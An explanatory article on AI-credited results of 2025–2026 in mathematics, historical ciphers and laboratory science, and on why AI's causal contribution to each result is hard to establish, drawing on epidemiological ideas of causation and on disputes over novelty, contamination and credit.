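# AI-driven breakthroughs in science and the arts: the evidence, and why AI's share is hard to establish

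## What it means to say that AI produced a result

Since 2025, people have credited artificial intelligence (AI) systems with proofs of famous conjectures, findings in biology, prize-winning images and songs that reached the charts. Many of these systems build on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text, including computer code and mathematical proofs. An "AI-driven breakthrough" is a new result or work that experts in its field judge important and that would not have appeared, or not nearly so soon, without an AI system. Experts can judge importance by examining the result, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the AI system, and developers seldom address that question when they announce a success.

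Announcements of AI-driven results differ in how they describe the AI's role. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several from 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can reverse a map built from polynomials, and said that the discovery had involved using Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The first announcement describes an AI doing mathematics and the second describes a person using one, but neither shows how the work was divided.

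### Five claims in one headline

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a first discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 Claude agents, copies of its model that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. They had picked out a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) has a title that sounds like one question. Anyone who wants to answer it has five things to find out:

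- whether the result is correct;
- whether it is new;
- whether it matters;
- whether AI supplied the decisive step;
- whether it would have come about without AI.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. A University of Copenhagen researcher said the pattern matched his own team's work, which bears on whether it was new. A biologist wrote in a post, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, which bears on whether the finding was important. The pattern would still exist in the DNA even if both objections were right.

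Correctness is the easiest of the five to settle, at least in mathematics. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, whose rules are strict enough for a computer program to check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a submission only if it proves exactly the statement they set, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh run through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same thing as the theorem in the paper. Tian and Narayanan (2026) warn in *From Formulation to Articulation*, a survey of AI-assisted results in information theory, that this can take real work. Laboratory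 scientists have no equivalent of Lean, and correctness is hardly a question for songs.

Newness is harder to establish because of contamination, which occurs when the material a model learned from or could look up contains a solution or its main ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a complete solution from the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known techniques, as much legitimate human research also does. Choosing an open problem rules out copying a complete solution but does not guarantee a new idea. Even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and experts can need time to recognise how small it is.

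Thomas Bloom runs the public website that catalogues the Erdős problems, the more than 1,000 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. He writes that many of those solved by AI systems were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website drew attention to them again, and that the solutions modified well-known techniques in straightforward ways. He counts the unit distance conjecture among the exceptions. A report that AI solved an Erdős problem may therefore describe a major event in a field or the solution to a question nobody was working on.

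The size of a contribution is a poor guide to how decisive it was. Tian and Narayanan point out that a short lemma, an auxiliary result used to prove a theorem, may remove the main obstacle to the whole proof. Conversely, a long argument from a model may depend on a single human correction.

Who supplied a step is also a separate question from who checked it. A lemma supplied by a model still came from the model, even if mathematicians then checked it line by line. If a mathematician wrote nearly all of a proof by hand but relied on a model's lemma that nobody examined, the theorem as a whole remains unchecked. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a company that publishes a formal proof has shown that the result is correct but not who produced it. On the Erdős website, some submissions are known to come from AI but have not been verified. Tao notes that the site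 holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct, and that no human expert has yet volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

### The difference AI made

Epidemiologists often have to say what caused an illness to which many things contributed, and their definition of a cause also works well for AI's role in a result. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a disease event as something that came before the event and without which, with other conditions fixed, the event would not have happened at all or would have happened later. For a result involving AI, the counterfactual is what would have happened if people had not used the AI and everything else had been the same. AI's causal contribution is the difference between that and what did happen, whether in the result appearing at all, when it appeared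 or how good it was.

This definition covers both results that would never have appeared without AI and results that would have appeared later. For a theorem, "never" is nearly indefensible, because a true statement stays true and someone might prove it in fifty years. "Later" is easier to defend, but it could mean a week or a century, so an announcement that omits the length of the delay conveys little. Nobody else would have made the same song or picture, so the useful comparison for those is with what the maker would have done instead. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* credits Greenland and Robins with separating excess cases, which would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part, perhaps only by making the illness occur sooner.

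Suppose a mathematician picks one problem out of hundreds because she suspects it can now be solved. A model finds a proof with a gap in it, and a colleague notices the gap and repairs it. If any of the three had been missing, there would have been no theorem, at least not that year. Each can therefore be credited with 100% of the result, for a total of 300%. The total can exceed 100% because several contributions can each be necessary to the same result.

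Rothman and Greenland show why with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, out of 100,000 people, there is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both causes and are counted once for each. With more causes, the total has no upper limit.

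They also give a poultry example that fits the AI debate fairly well. Some fowl develop yellow legs only if they belong to a susceptible strain and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Each has correctly reported what varied on their own farm. Similarly, a developer who gives one problem to five models will find that success depends on the model, while a department where everyone has the same model will find that the people who choose problems well get the theorems.

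There is reason to distrust any statement that a result was "80% AI". Tian and Narayanan reject such figures because measuring hours, words, proof steps or originality would each give a different number, and because the contributions depend on one another. For example, a human may have made the AI's lemma possible by first reducing the problem.

If, in this example, a rival working without AI would have published the same theorem a month later, then AI's contribution was to give mathematics the theorem only one month sooner. The proof is still just as correct and important, it was still new when it came out, and the model still found it.

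If the rival also uses AI, "without AI" becomes ambiguous, because it may mean without this system in this project or without AI anywhere. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture is, roughly, about which one-bit summary of a string of random bits reveals the most about a noisy copy of the string. In September 2026 three teams posted separate proofs of it, and Tian and Narayanan record AI assistance in all three. If any one team had worked without AI, the conjecture would still have been proved that month, but nobody knows when it would have been proved if none of them had used AI. Each system therefore made almost no difference to the date, although AI as a whole may have saved years. The dispute over the DNA pattern involves the same ambiguity, since The Irish Times reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude.

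### Instrument or discoverer

MIT Technology Review attributes part of the irritation with Anthropic's announcement to AI companies' habit of presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. There are serious arguments for both views.

The better case for calling AI an "instrument" comes from Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. They accept that AI research agents can carry out parts of a study with considerable autonomy and have causal agency, the capacity to make things happen. But they argue that the agents lack moral agency, the capacity to act on an understanding of one's duties. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the breakage, but the parent has to answer for it. A mechanic may call a faulty fuel pump "responsible" for a car's loss of power without blaming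 the pump. Science depends on people who answer for their claims when data turn out to be irreproducible, and on this view a system that cannot do so is neither an author nor a scientist. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot be answerable for papers but denies that authorship in the sciences requires it.

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, raises a different objection, that discovery takes competence and self-reflection, which current AI lacks. Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed regular bursts in the output of a new radio telescope. She called them "scruff" and could not explain them or say whether they fitted any astrophysical model, but she had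 discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman argue that success in exposing or bridging a gap in knowledge makes a discoverer, whatever goes on inside the discoverer's head.

Their main AI case is bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes, which arrive one at a time, into as few bins as possible. A language model wrote candidate rules for choosing a bin. A separate program tested each rule, and the best ones went back to the model as examples, for about a million rounds. This process produced a rule that nobody had considered, which packs tightly while avoiding small unusable gaps. On their account, the system counts as a discoverer because the researchers "could not have gotten there alone", unlike a pocket calculator, which only speeds up solutions that people could in principle already get.

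That last step is a counterfactual claim, and Duede and Friedman assert it without evidence about what the researchers would have found by other means. A microscope would pass the same test, since nobody sees bacteria with the naked eye. The argument that AI is only an instrument also has a gap, because who must answer for a finding is a different question from who found it. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and that Tao quotes, reserves credit and responsibility for humans, but a rule about credit doesn't settle who found a result either. The declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they used, which would make little sense if the tools made no difference.

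Part of the disagreement is about how much of the scientific process a system has to carry out. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) does not count programs that only predict as AI Scientists, however valuable their predictions. He does count Adam, a robot from his own line of research, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to decide among them, and revised its probabilities. In his view, Adam discovered new knowledge autonomously. Duede and Friedman would credit a pure prediction program with a discovery, but they don't go as far as calling an AI a scientist or giving it a prize. The two sides therefore disagree less about what the machines do than about which words imply honour and blame. A system can make a large causal contribution whether or not it is called a scientist, just as the microscope did in whole branches of biology that would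 have developed later without it.

### What a typical announcement leaves out

Tao complains that most of the public evidence about AI in mathematics does not come from controlled conditions, and that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would welcome it. He names four things that usually go unreported, and Adamczewski and Bloom list them and add a fifth.

Unreported failures are the most familiar omission. If a company announces ten solved problems, it matters whether it tried twelve or two thousand, and usually only the company knows. A company may also not disclose how many attempts and how much computing it used on a single problem. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether the model finds the proof on most runs or found it only on the five-hundredth.

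Human guidance covers everything that people supplied: choosing the problem, writing prompts, giving hints and corrections, selecting among outputs, and checking and rewriting them. Mathematically sophisticated users were probably involved in many of these results. Their insight may have guided the search, but the extent is unknown while their prompts remain private. The fourth unknown is contamination, meaning that some of a solution may already have been in print. Even an honest developer may be unable to say how much.

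Adamczewski and Bloom also note that developers rarely run different models on the same problems under the same conditions. Nobody can say, therefore, when models first became capable of a given proof, or whether a competitor's model would have found it too. A company selling a new model has little reason to test whether an older one could have produced the same result.

Even a developer who disclosed all five could leave open the counterfactual of what people would have achieved without AI. Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. A single well-documented case can establish that a result is correct and important, and occasionally that a model found the key step. Prompts, logs and drafts can show how much people contributed, if someone kept them and releases them in full. Counts of attempts make it possible to calculate a success rate. Tests that fix the problems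 in advance remove both hidden failures and human guidance. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, gives every model the same 68 open problems and the same budget. Controlled experiments compare people working with AI to people working without it, which is the closest anyone gets to observing the counterfactual. Large-scale studies of publications, patents and drug trials cover whole fields, but they have to infer from imperfect comparisons what those fields would have produced without AI.

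## Cases in mathematics, where the result can be checked

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". GPT-5 had located solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post, as Olson (2025) recounted in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

ChatGPT was useful for finding existing solutions. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website when he saw Problem 339, which seemed too easy to still be open. He says in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that in the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions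 to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Since Sawhney had usually found such references in the end, AI's contribution here was mostly to save time.

On the website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, and some solutions are very hard to find. Google's Gemini model found the answer to Problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, which did not present it as a solution. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he believed to be the first by a language model working on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977, and that ten days later Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to Problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier solution to that problem,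 which is the usual kind of evidence that a proof is new.

Barreto and Price had also noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This wording is also human guidance, though it contains no mathematics.

### The unit distance conjecture

Nine dots in a row, an inch apart, make eight pairs that are an inch apart. A three-by-three grid makes 12. In 1946 Erdős asked for the largest number of such pairs that n points can make, and he found a way to get more than the simple grid gives. In a large grid with one-inch spacing, a point has only four neighbours one inch away, but it has 12 that are 5 inches away and 16 that are √65 inches away, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). So one can pick a distance that occurs very often and shrink the grid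 until that distance is one inch.

Distances that give each point more partners are longer and need a larger grid, which limits the gain. Erdős's method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1. The best known upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that do keep it above 1. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. A number in one of these systems corresponds to a point with many coordinates, each of them a position in a plane. The construction depends on a large supply of numbers whose every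 coordinate has length exactly 1. Adding one of them to any point in the system gives another point, which differs from the original by length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each point gives a set of points in the plane, where the original point and the new one are still at distance 1.

As the number of coordinates grows, the number of points and the number of partners a typical point has both grow exponentially. The number of partners therefore grows as a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős thought impossible. Number theorists could already use Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable number systems exist.

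According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, and staff had run it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) states that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, never the original output. The account of how little help the model had therefore comes from OpenAI.

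Mathematicians did considerable work afterwards. Will Sawin simplified the argument by noticing that it needs only one prime number, where the model had used several. In the nine mathematicians' short proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114, the figure Senger (2026) gives in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

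The nine also traced the main ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built number systems with stronger properties than the proof requires. OpenAI's paper did not properly credit some of this literature. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, observes that if a human author had left out such references, colleagues would assume the author had reached the ideas independently, but nobody can assume that of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier papers.

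Wood also believes that if the experts who worked through the proof had spent the same time looking for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them, and most people thought the conjecture was true. AI's causal contribution depends on what people would have done without it, so even if she is right that the experts could have found a counterexample, this does little to reduce AI's contribution.

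Sawin explains why even a determined mathematician might have given up. Any single number system, however exotic, gives the same count as Erdős's grid, so the first calculations give no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying number systems of limited size. He had considered letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Finding the construction without AI could have taken two more years or twenty, but a delay of centuries is hard to believe, because an expert had already come within a step or two of it.

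### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns several, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map does not fold or crush space around any point, so one can reverse it near any point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether another polynomial map can then always reverse the whole map, and the Jacobian conjecture is that one always can.

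On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted three polynomials in three variables that disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Their Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated the next day. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

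The map is easy to check but looks almost impossible to find by trial. Tao counted the terms and coefficients in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. For polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have as many as 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

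The human contribution is clear only in outline. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem and that Alpöge had Claude Fable 5 work on it during the World Cup final. Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that beyond the use of Claude it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example.

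People offered explanations within days, and Tao's is the easiest to follow. He multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, any of which could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But as long as the linear factor's root is distinct from the other two, one can still tell which root is which after a small change to the factors, and so can undo the multiplication locally. Tao then restricts this space of factors to a slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He verified that such a slice exists but had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

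By 30 July Shuhong Gao had counterexamples in every dimension above two. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) states that the main idea was his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

Van den Essen wanted to know whether someone could have found the map without AI. He started from x + x²y + x³z, made the simplest choice at each later step, and reached a map that is the same as Alpöge's up to rescaling. The derivation requires little more than solving equations for a few coefficients. But he had already seen Alpöge's map, so he knew that the conjecture was false in three dimensions, and a former student had pointed out to him that one of the map's three polynomials factorises, which suggested the starting point. His paper is good evidence that a person could have found the map without AI, but much weaker evidence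 that anyone would have, since specialists like him had not found it in decades of work.

Some mathematicians questioned how much the answer was worth. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia said it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", and that a proof of the conjecture would have taught more. Mathew said one could check the map, but it would be nice to have a story. Tao and others have since partly supplied one.

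### Recombination or a new idea

The tools in the unit distance proof were old, and van den Essen's derivation is elementary, which raises the question of whether AI systems only recombine what people already know. To make this question more exact, Timothy Gowers, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints with which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The first term reflects that an expert could try every possible hint of that length. A proof that only combines familiar methods should need a few generic hints, whereas a new idea would take many bits to convey.

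For the unit distance proof, Gowers imagined being told to look for a counterexample, then to generalise the known construction. With Sawin's help, he added a more specific hint, to use a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes small. Together, the hints seemed fairly short to him. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related Erdős problem on distinct distances, would need quite a bit more hinting, though he called all of this wild speculation.

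Even a short hint can be valuable. "Look for a counterexample" carries only one bit of information, because the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers had thought about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove it. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes something close to an experiment on this. Its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved and asked whether this meant there might be a small counterexample to a related conjecture. The model produced a counterexample in four variables with no further help. Claude Fable 5, shown that example, found one in three variables. Measuring how much the hint helped would require asking the same model the same question many times without it.

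Experts who read the unit distance proof disagreed about how original it was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Tsimerman warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Gowers's measure is open to the same bias, since people chose his hints after they had seen the answer. Nobody has calculated the measure for any of these proofs.

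Even a precise number would not measure AI's causal contribution, because a model that only combines two known methods may still have brought the result forward by twenty years.

### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next model, in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the mathematical arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The tokens (text the model processed and produced) needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his link blog the same day that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving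 them.

According to the original announcement, the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how, within a week, specialists found recent progress behind two of the most exciting results.

One of the two is about how tightly equal balls can fill a space of a thousand dimensions or more. OpenAI's result lowered the general upper limit on the density. Nobody had improved that limit since 1978, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The proof depends on an argument that the manuscript presented as original. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published that argument with a collaborator in 2016. He said that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised him, that the pattern seemed "completely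 systematic", and that it pointed to research misconduct.

The other result is about groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if it can be approximated as closely as desired by simpler, finite systems. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, but nobody knew whether every group is sofic until OpenAI's paper proved that at least one is not. The key step in the proof combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, but found the result less novel than it had seemed once he read the paper as he would a human's.

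Fournier-Facio blamed OpenAI's publicity, not its mathematicians, who in his view had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement, which now says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

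The old wording, that the problem had seen no progress for ten years, implied that without AI it would probably have stayed unsolved for many more. If two papers had already supplied the ingredients, the later one in 2019, other people may have been fairly close. Then again, group theorists had seven years to combine the papers and did not. OpenAI's statement on attribution says that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent the system's contribution. That does not help much here, because it concerns the model and the people who ran it, while Miller's complaint was about the people whose work came before.

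Mathematicians could know that the proofs were correct without settling any of this. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a step they leave unproved, and the files for all ten results don't contain the word, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). But Lean accepts a valid step whether it is new or taken from a 2016 paper.

A formal proof shows which earlier theorems it takes as given. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that relies on two earlier human theorems without proving them, one of them from Golod–Shafarevich theory. A separate version, more than twice as long, relies on the same two. The files don't show which papers the model learned its strategy from, and if a file proves a borrowed argument afresh, it may contain no sign that the argument was borrowed.

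### Navier–Stokes and the question of private work

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for showing whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth under these equations. If not, it can develop a singularity, a place where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that singularities can form.

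Humans developed the approach that led to the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They stacked an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination developed a singularity. The method relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. In their results, that force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

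Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent about a year on that task, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August they succeeded for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They made the result public late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail what its staff did. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they set a new model to work on all the prize problems still open. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that call for a proof, and other groups the versions that call for a disproof. After about 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes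 and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to share each group's most useful insights with other groups. The group that found the proof, roughly 10,000 agents working at once, had received this kind of guidance. The work took about 88 hours and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), cost millions of dollars in computing. Staff gave much more guidance than the single prompt described in early news reports.

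Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex throughout and thought that their prompts were private. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's model had had access to them. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that he asked Bubeck whether it had. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said no but would not answer when asked whether the model's training had involved user data. Bubeck later told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI said in a written statement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, but that, while unlikely, it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models.

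OpenAI's firm denial covers only what people and agents could see during those days in September. Buckmaster had also asked what the model learned from beforehand, and OpenAI says it does not know for certain. The mathematics does not settle the question either. OpenAI's Euler proof used different methods from the pair's and is about a fluid with no outside force, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The similarity could be innocent, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their programme and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. To rule out that the model had learned from the pair's sessions, OpenAI would have to train the same model without them and run it again.

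The rumour is the only influence that nobody disputes. It contained no mathematics, and it was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a prize problem. But it made such problems seem within reach of current AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that it had prompted the effort. In Gowers's terms, it was a very short hint with a large effect, since without it OpenAI might not have spent millions of dollars on the problem that week.

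Some researchers have responded by giving AI companies less to learn from. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on scientists' fear of losing out to AI, describes a biologist in Münster who now uses AI only to check code, after replacing her variable names with generic labels. But the chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, argues in the same report that AI agents could still beat researchers to an answer using only published knowledge.

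Some specialists may also feel that OpenAI solved the prize problem through a loophole, because the method depends on the outside force, which most of them leave out when they state the problem. The company does not intend to claim the prize. Buckmaster and Alpöge already had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, so OpenAI's system may have brought the full result forward by only months or even weeks. However, their competing effort also depended on AI. Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas both teams used, said that it would have been nice to do it themselves.

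### Later results, and work after the discovery

In October 2026, the month OpenAI released 372 groups of results, a paper by two computer scientists handled a model's proof differently. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Researchers had assumed that the running times had to grow essentially as n² and n³ respectively, and had used those assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the change in the 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1% of the work, so the paper's importance is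 almost entirely theoretical.

An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it, so the paper presents their revised version. Comparing it with the model's own version would show how much they added. Like Sawin's improvement of the unit distance exponent, their work made the result better but was not needed to obtain it.

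In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof found with AI followed in November. In May, Gowers had been relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Many of the other well-known results of 2026 were also counterexamples, but the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, and trying examples cannot prove it.

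Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for 167 years, which is good evidence that AI made the proof come much sooner. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two people in Madrid had come close to solving the Navier–Stokes question even though it had been open for about 90 years.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result. The problem concerns operators on a space with infinitely many dimensions that respect addition and scaling and stretch nothing by more than a fixed factor. The question is whether every such operator must send some closed part of the space into itself, other than the whole space and the part that contains only zero. The paper constructs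 an operator that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. The signature credits Claude, but it doesn't show how many problems the company tried or whether anyone had suggested looking for a counterexample.

### Historical ciphers

A solution to an old cipher is about as easy to check as a polynomial map. If a proposed key turns a long encrypted letter into coherent French, it is almost certainly right, because a wrong key produces gibberish. In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

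Readable text confirms that a decipherment is right, but it doesn't show how much of the work the engineer did or whether an archive already held an unencrypted copy of the letter. The timing is better evidence of the difference AI made. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to solve most of the list since mid-September. These ciphers had gone unsolved for years, some of them for centuries, so it is unlikely that they were all solved within a few weeks by coincidence. Some of the increase may have come from newcomers who tried the list because they had heard that AI was solving it.

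## Cases in the laboratory sciences

Laboratory scientists seldom get the kind of confirmation that a readable letter or Lean's kernel provides. Their work involves choosing a question, gathering data, forming a hypothesis, testing it by experiment and interpreting the outcome. AI can contribute to any of these steps, and people usually do the rest. A system that proposed the hypothesis may have had no part in choosing the question or running the experiment, so one has to assess AI's contribution to each step separately.

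Errors can also occur at any step. An experiment may fail because a sample was spoiled, even though the hypothesis is right, or succeed for an unrelated reason. Other laboratories usually discover such errors by repeating the work, which can take years.

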